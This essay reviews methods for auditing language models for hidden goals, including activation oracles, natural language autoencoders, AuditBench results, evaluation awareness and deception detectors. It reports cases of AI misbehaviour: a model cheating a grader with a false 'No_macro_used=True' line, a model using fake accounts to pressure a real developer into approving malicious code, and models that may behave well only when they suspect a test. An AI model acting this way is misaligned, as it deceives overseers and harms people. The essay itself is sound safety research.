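This position has a lot in its favour. The planted goal wasn't used to train the oracles or write the text for the NLA, so an audit can show that a tool is useless, as it did with honesty steering. Comparing the results with those of an agent that has no special tools also shows whether the tool was worth using, which a reconstruction score can't do. And an auditor who can check leads doesn't need them all to be true. For example, an NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude mistook English speakers for Russians, and this lead was useful because researchers followed it up and found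 faulty training data.

The argument is weaker when nobody can check the lead. A doctor can use an unreliable screening test if a biopsy will confirm the result, but the same test is a poor basis for surgery. An auditor who cites an NLA's description as evidence that a model has no hidden goal needs the description to be accurate, and a good record of finding planted goals doesn't show that it is.

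The DeepMind team also warns that researchers can succeed at the substitute task without making progress on the real aim. A lie detector that reacts only to explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on planted lies but miss strategic deception. The team considers specially built model organisms artificial enough that projects using them need a stronger justification than usual.

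### Planted goals and natural ones

A goal that arises during ordinary training may be harder to find than one that researchers add at the end. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that, in tests on AuditBench, the weight changes that produce a planted behaviour are so concentrated that keeping only the main direction of change in each weight matrix is enough to isolate the behaviour. The changes that produce a gradually developed goal might be less concentrated, and there might be no earlier version of the model to compare with.

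In AuditBench, the agent's success depended heavily on how the behaviours were planted. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on document-trained models with the milder concealment training, but in only 22.2 per cent on conversation-trained models with the stricter kind. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group better resembles future models, and they recommend testing tools on many kinds of model.

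Researchers normally train an activation oracle on a clean model, then use it to audit copies with planted behaviours. But if a goal had arisen early in training, there might be no clean model to train on. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues imitated this situation by training oracles on small models that already had a planted preference, either for Italian food or for submarines. The Italian-food oracle detected the submarine preference about as well as an oracle trained on a clean model did, but it rarely detected the preference for Italian food. The submarine oracle had the opposite weakness. Similarly, when models hid a secret word, oracles were much worse at finding the word hidden by the model they had trained on.

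Their explanation, which they offer as a rough intuition, divides the activation for a prompt *x* into

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x) + q(x),$$

where μ is the model's average activation, δ(*x*) reflects the content of the prompt and *q*(*x*) comes from the planted preference. The correct answers in the oracle's training depend only on the prompt's content, so the oracle learns to ignore μ. If *q* is present throughout training, the oracle learns to ignore that too.

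This was a worst case, since the models expressed the preference fully from the start of the oracle's training. Not every tool fails in such conditions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started their NLA from the model organism itself, as they would have to with a production model, and it still helped the agent find the goal. But an oracle's success on a model organism with a clean ancestor is little evidence of how it would do on a model without one.

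### Answers that are already in the text

An auditor can often find a planted behaviour just by talking to the model. In AuditBench, the agent reliably detected flattery, attempts at emotional bonding and self-promotion this way, because the models displayed them in ordinary answers. So finding these behaviours with an oracle would not be evidence that the oracle can interpret activations.

Oracles can also take their answers from nearby text. Much of their training is recovering the words around an activation, so an oracle might report that a model is unsure about modular arithmetic just because the previous sentence mentioned it. Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion and designed several tests to detect it.

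In one test, they gave a model either a complete problem or one that lacked a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They inserted the same neutral words into the model's reasoning both times and gave the oracle the activations at those words. If the oracle could detect that the model was missing something, its answers should have differed. It gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases, and reported missing information in 59 per cent of the cases where nothing was missing.

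In another test, they changed a model's earlier reasoning so that it reconsidered its answer for a different reason. The oracle's explanation changed correctly in 8 of 15 cases, but each time it repeated a word from just before the activations it had received. Oracles can also answer from what they learned in their own training. An oracle asked about facts that some Chinese models conceal did as well or better without any activations.

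Bauer and colleagues think some of the poor results come from how people test oracles. Oracles built on the model Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything, which gave 50 per cent accuracy on one test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. But the oracle usually gave "Yes" a higher probability when the model was being sycophantic. Scored by how often it ranked a sycophantic case above an ordinary one, it got 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. This doesn't fully answer Jakkli and colleagues, who used the same kind of score on their own sycophancy test and got no more than about 0.60.

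Bauer and colleagues also found that an oracle explained a model's changes of mind better when it received activations from the last 50 words or word pieces rather than just the last one. Its average mark rose from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5, higher than that of an ordinary copy of the model asked to explain the full text. Oracles may therefore sometimes add to what a reader could learn from the text, but an average mark of 2.10 is still low.

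### Tools tuned on known organisms

Developers who know the planted goal can adjust a tool until it finds that goal. Sheshadri and colleagues set their tools' thresholds and strengths using 12 of the 56 models, then included those 12 in the final results. One of the 12, a document-trained model that opposes AI regulation, is also one of their main examples of an interpretability tool succeeding. The sparse autoencoder raised the agent's success on this model from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16, but the team had used the same model to decide which features the tool should show.

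Prior knowledge also helped the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it at a layer where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. The NLAs that failed to mention reward models were trained at a layer two thirds of the way through the model, where the team had placed its NLAs for other evaluations. An auditor who did not know the goal would have had less reason to try the layer that worked.

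All 12 models that AuditBench used for tuning had the milder concealment training, and the interpretability tools did worse than ordinary conversation on models with the stricter kind. The developers may have fitted the tools too closely to the models with milder training, or the models with stricter training may simply be harder to audit. The 12 tuning models cover only six of the 14 behaviours. Comparing the tools' benefit on those six with their benefit on the other eight, among models with the same training, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

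## Audits of models whose goals are unknown

An ordinary production model has no planted goal, so auditors have to infer its goals from its activations and its behaviour in tests. But a model may behave well only because it detects signs of a test.

Evaluation awareness is a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Models sometimes mention this suspicion in their written reasoning, but a model could also have it without mentioning it. One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. However, the natural language autoencoder (NLA) produced the description "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" for one of the model's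 activations. If that description is true, the run is weak evidence about how the model would treat a real engineer.

### Measuring a belief nobody can observe

Nobody can directly check what Opus 4.6 believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken the belief and tested whether a measure based on the NLA rose or fell accordingly.

To measure test awareness, a program picks 50 random tokens from the audited model's side of a transcript, and the NLA describes the activation at each one. A language model then grades each description for signs that the audited model recognised a test. The transcript counts as showing awareness if at least one description is graded positive. A separate grader looks for awareness in the text the audited model wrote.

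The first manipulation compared 16 tests with real use. Anthropic reports that the measure found awareness of being tested on 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16 per cent of runs of a test for destructive actions such as deleting important files. The figure was under 1 per cent in ordinary claude.ai conversations. The measure also flagged two of 50 coding sessions from within the company, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this rate as a rough noise level. Awareness exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of the 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its text.

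For the second manipulation, they computed the difference between the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched prompt without that statement. On all six tests they tried, measured awareness rose when they added this difference to the model's activations and fell when they subtracted it.

In the third, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to make them more realistic. One original was a chemistry question with laboratory data and four lettered options. The new version began "Hey, I ran an NMR on a compound I just synthesized in lab" and asked for help choosing among the same four compounds. Measured awareness was lower or unchanged on all 11 tests, though several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

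This is construct validation of the kind Cronbach and Meehl described. Any of the three predictions could have failed, so their success is evidence, but some of it is stronger than the rest. The comparison between tests and real conversations is weaker evidence because the two differ in many other ways. The steering result was close to guaranteed, because the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA describes. Any NLA that can read activations should then mention testing, whether or not the model uses the idea. Stronger evidence comes from three tests where Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote about its suspicions, since subtracting the vector also made it do so less often. Of the three predictions, the one about realistic rewrites was the best controlled, because the task stayed the same.

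On the blackmail test, the NLA measure detected suspicion less often than the model wrote that it suspected a test. This is partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. But the NLA's descriptions did not mention suspicion even right next to the sentence in which the model voiced it. The model's written statements are the closest thing in the study to known correct answers, and the measure did badly against them, so a low reading is poor evidence that a model suspects nothing.

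### What the percentages mean

The rule that one description in 50 is enough makes the percentages hard to interpret. If each description has a chance *f* of being positive, and the descriptions are independent, the chance of flagging a transcript is

$$1-(1-f)^{50}.$$

This is 5 per cent when *f* is 0.1 per cent and 26 per cent when *f* is 0.6 per cent. So the SWE-bench figure could come from about 6 positive descriptions in 1,000. With 200 tokens per transcript instead of 50, the same rate of positive descriptions would flag 70 per cent of transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and warn that the measure is not calibrated, so a reading of 20 per cent doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20 per cent of the time. They recommend the measure only for comparing one test or condition with another.

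The same formula shows how accurate the grader has to be. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with it on 97 per cent of them. That agreement doesn't show the grader is accurate enough, because a grader that wrongly flagged just 1 description in 100 would flag 39 per cent of transcripts. The low rate on claude.ai conversations is better evidence, since to stay under 1 per cent there, the grader must wrongly flag fewer than about 1 description in 5,000. It could still make more mistakes on text that resembles an exam, and these would seldom show up in the conversations.

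Agreement between people and the grader also shows only that both interpret the descriptions in the same way. A description that mentioned "a complex GPQA-style question" counted as awareness, while one that mentioned the format of an Indian chemistry exam did not. The distinction is sensible, since only GPQA, a well-known set of hard science questions, is a test for AI models. But a model might recognise the style of GPQA without believing that anyone is testing it, just as a student can recognise an old exam question in a textbook without thinking she is sitting the exam.

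### Suspicion or an artificial-looking prompt

Šekrst and Geld raise this objection to the whole study. They accept that some state inside the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but argue that a state tracking how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would respond to the manipulations in the same way. For example, the rewritten chemistry question looks less like a test and also less artificial. The objection applies less well to the steering experiment, because its two prompts differed in a statement about testing, not in format. Even so, the vector might represent only the topic of testing, which is what the measure picked up in the two coding sessions about evaluations.

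A further experiment could separate these possibilities by varying the look of a prompt and the evidence of a test independently:

| Prompt | If the state is a belief about testing | If the state tracks artificial-looking prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Exam-style question in a benchmark run | High | High |
| Exam-style question from a teacher who is preparing an answer key | Low | High |
| Casual request, with a file showing that the company and its staff are invented | High | Low |
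| Casual request with no such file | Low | Low |

The existing manipulations mostly compare the first row with the last, where the two accounts predict the same result. Testing the middle rows would distinguish them. The experiment also needs a control for topic, such as a casual request with a file about the evaluation of some other model. If that file raised the measure as much as the one about invented staff, the NLA's output would reflect the topic of the text rather than what the model concludes from it.

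The result might well be mixed, because an artificial-looking prompt is a reason to suspect a test. The comparison to examine is between prompts that look the same but differ in other evidence of a test. A model with a real belief about whether it is being tested should respond to that difference.

A belief should also affect what the model does. Šekrst and Geld suggest testing claims about a model's beliefs by editing the explanation, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they changed a rabbit to a mouse in one. An auditor would change "the model thinks this is a test" to "the model thinks this is real" and measure how much the rebuilt activation changes. If it hardly changes, the reconstruction score did not support the claim. If it does change, the auditor can apply the difference to the model and observe its behaviour.

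A change in behaviour would still need interpreting. Šekrst and Geld point out that when editing "reward" to "penalty" made Opus 4.6 choose odd numbers more often, the model may simply have reacted to the vector as it would to a prompt with the same content. Researchers could get a more specific prediction by using two sets of tests, one where the examiners seem to want caution and another where they seem to want boldness. A model that believes it is in a test and wants to pass should become more cautious in the first set and bolder in the second, while a fixed reaction to the format would push it the same way in both.

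### Why deception is harder to label

Deception involves more than evaluation awareness, which is a single belief a model has about its own situation. A model deceives someone if it conveys something it believes to be false in order to make that person believe it, so an auditor has to establish the belief, the aim and the connection between them. Hidden goals are also hard to identify, because different goals can lead to the same behaviour in every situation anyone has tested.

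A case from the audit of Opus 4.6 shows how hard it can be to tell why a model leaves something out. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict, although it had been told to report results accurately and told that the user could not see the tool's output. It may have wanted to hide the discrepancy. It may also have trusted its own arithmetic and considered the faulty tool irrelevant, or hardly used the tool's result.

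The NLA's descriptions mentioned deception only at the misreported answer, not before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive. They then traced which features contributed to the answer, and found that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied more on that than on the tool's output. This is good independent evidence for their account of where the answer came from, but it doesn't explain why the model kept quiet about the tool.

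Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a case with higher stakes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

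Fake accounts are deceptive by any ordinary standard, but we can't infer the model's aims from them without knowing what it believed. If it thought the developer was part of the simulation, it dangerously failed to tell an exercise from real life. If it knew the developer was real, it was willing to harm somebody to finish a task. Newer models behaved better, and according to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because training improved or because the models were aware of the evaluation. Both explanations fit the test results, but they imply opposite behavior outside the tests.

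A deception detector is also hard to evaluate without agreed labels. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of the model Llama 3.3 70B. When set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses, their detector caught 95 to 99 per cent of responses labelled deceptive. The reliability of these figures depends on the labels. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argue that a proper evaluation requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that researchers currently lack them. They consider several ways around the problem and judge them useful but insufficient on their own.

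Wrong labels can make the better detector look worse. Suppose a test set contains 100 false answers labelled deceptive, but in 30 of them the model was merely mistaken. A detector that perfectly recognised deception would flag 70 and appear to miss 30 per cent, while one that only recognised false statements would flag all 100 and get a perfect score. The honest examples in the test set would not reveal the second detector's flaw if they were all true statements.

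### What a positive or negative result is worth

Suppose 5 per cent of models like the one under audit have a hidden goal. A test catches 80 per cent of the models that have one and wrongly flags 10 per cent of those that don't. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Hidden goal | No hidden goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Test negative | 10 | 855 | 865 |
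| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A positive result raises the probability of a hidden goal from 5 per cent to 40/135, or about 30 per cent. That is a good reason to investigate, but most flagged models have no hidden goal. A negative result lowers the probability to 10/865, or about 1 per cent.

Suppose the probability that a model has a hidden goal is 5 per cent before an audit. A check that every model passes leaves that probability unchanged. A good reconstruction score also leaves it unchanged if the sentence "the model has no hidden goal" helps to rebuild an activation as much when it is false as when it is true.

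The 5 per cent is a guess, and auditors may disagree about it. A positive result would raise a starting guess of 1 per cent to about 7 per cent, and a guess of 20 per cent to 67 per cent. But the auditors can still agree on how much evidence the test provides, because that does not depend on the starting guess. In this example, a positive result is eight times as likely from a model with a hidden goal as from one without.

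The other two numbers are harder to defend for a production model, because researchers have to estimate them from experience with other models. Those models usually have planted goals, and success varies greatly with how researchers planted and concealed the behaviour. If the test caught only 30 per cent of naturally arising goals, a positive result would raise the probability from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent, and a negative result would lower it to about 4 per cent.

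Evaluation awareness is a further problem because the models a test misses may all have passed for the same reason. If the 10 missed models passed by chance, a repeat test with independent errors would catch 8 of them, and the probability of a hidden goal after two negative results would be about 0.3 per cent. But if they passed because they recognised the test, all 10 would pass again, and the probability would be 10/779.5, or about 1.3 per cent. This is slightly higher than after the first test, because the second wrongly flags some clean models and so leaves fewer of them among the models that pass. To lower the probability, the auditor would need a test that these models don't recognise, or evidence from real use.

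### Independence, reference and stakes

Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions for admitting an NLA's description as evidence about a model.

The first requirement is independence. The check must be able to refute the description, and the verbalizer's training must not have been able to adapt to the check. The reconstruction score fails this requirement because training optimized it directly. The three manipulations of evaluation awareness meet it better, because the NLA was not trained to give different results for tests and conversations, and the measure could have stayed the same when Claude rewrote the prompts.

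The second condition is reference, which requires a description to be about the state in question and not merely caused by it. Suppose a state becomes active whenever a prompt mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso. It might stand for Texas, for those three cities as a group, or for large cities in the southern United States, and its activity on these prompts is consistent with all three. The words of a description also have other causes, including the verbalizer's fixed prompt and the summaries from its warm start. Šekrst and Geld therefore want reports to have separate fields for claims about what identifies a state and claims about what it does. Evaluation awareness meets this condition only in part. The experiments support the existence of a state that differs between tests and real use, but not the claim that this state is a belief.

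The third condition, stakes, is that the standard of evidence should rise with the harm a mistake could cause. In exploratory work, a description with a known error rate and clearly separated fields would be acceptable. In an audit, a claim about what a state does should pass an intervention check before it enters the record. For example, if retraining a model costs 1 unit and releasing it with a hidden goal would cause a loss of 50, a 1.2 per cent chance of a hidden goal means an expected loss of 0.6 units. This is less than the cost of retraining, so release is the better choice. If the loss would be 200 units, the expected loss is 2.4, and the same test result no longer justifies release.

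An NLA's rate of false claims about the input text, which anyone can check, is a doubtful lower bound on its rate of false claims about the model's processing. Šekrst and Geld propose this bound because claims about processing are harder to verify, but that does not necessarily make them more likely to be false. An NLA that invents names and quotations might be better at recognising a general state such as suspicion, much as its claims about themes are more accurate than its claims about details. The rate is still worth publishing as a warning, though it should not be treated as a bound.

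Šekrst and Geld also argue that the advice to verify NLA descriptions by other means fails where auditors need it most, because auditors have no ground truth about a production model's hidden aims. They are right that this ground truth is missing, but their own proposal shows that an auditor can test a description without it. To test a description by intervention, the auditor only needs to predict what the model will do if the description is true and what it will do if it is false. Auditors can often make such predictions about a suspected goal, though rarely about every alternative to it.

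### Interpretability in system cards

Anthropic used NLAs in its audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The Mythos system card, which describes the model and the tests Anthropic ran before release, gives an example of what NLAs can add. During training, the model had to complete a programming task without using macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. The NLA's descriptions, unlike the model's own text, referred to somebody grading the task and described the line as an attempt to mislead them.

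The script itself shows that the line is false. The motive comes from the NLA's descriptions, and it distinguishes cheating from, say, copying the requirement into the script before deciding how to write the code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present these descriptions as evidence of unspoken reasoning about grading. They then studied the same kind of reasoning in Opus 4.6, using the prompt that rewarded even numbers. That experiment makes it more plausible that NLAs can detect such reasoning, but it doesn't check the claim about this script because it used a different model and task. Repeating the programming task many times with and without signs of a grader, and counting how often the false line appears, would be a more direct check.

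Anthropic made stronger claims in its public announcement than in the research paper. It wrote that NLAs "revealed" that Claude was thinking about how to avoid detection, and described the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text. In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that NLA descriptions can be wrong and that errors about internal reasoning are hard to catch. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read only the headline will treat a description as testimony, or the lack of one as proof of innocence.

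The second mistake, missing a hidden goal, could be the more serious. An NLA produces hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover all of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and transcripts in real audits are often longer. An auditor who finds no sign of a hidden goal has therefore usually examined only part of the transcript, using a tool that failed to reveal suspicions the model had put in writing.

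The most defensible claim about evaluation awareness is that Opus 4.6 shows more signs of recognising a test on some evaluations than on others. Developers should put less trust in its good behaviour on the evaluations where it shows more of these signs. This is useful to report in a system card, and it holds even if the apparent awareness turns out to be a reaction to artificial prompts, provided that the reaction changes how the model behaves.

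Interpretability is also only one source of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits. It treats evaluation awareness as a question of whether results from the fixed tests carry over to real use. Monitoring real use partly avoids this problem because a model doing real work is less likely to suspect a test, but monitoring can find misbehaviour only after it has begun.

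### Outsiders judging the evidence

Developers also combine such evidence into an argument about risk, and outsiders can examine whether the conclusion follows. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour in general and that the company does not know about. The report gives four reasons: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way the company trained its current models, and the results of its alignment assessment. It also concedes that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. If so, the assessment is weaker evidence, and so is any experience with earlier models that came from similar tests, which makes the four reasons less independent than they appear.

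METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, has reviewed several of these arguments. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, partly because the models' capabilities were limited, but warned that Anthropic's evaluations could miss misaligned reasoning. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the corresponding report on Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted version.

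Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published the latest review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was again that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but they attributed this mainly to limits on what the models could do rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

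That last doubt matters most for weighing the evidence, because if a dangerous model would have produced much the same reassuring results, they should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk, however many there are. An argument from limited capabilities avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on knowing the model's goals. But it gets weaker as models become more capable, and the hacking exercise shows how much harm a model can already do when it departs from its assigned task.

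Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Outsiders who only read a company's account can judge whether its argument is coherent, but they cannot run a test that might refute it. Still, the internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.
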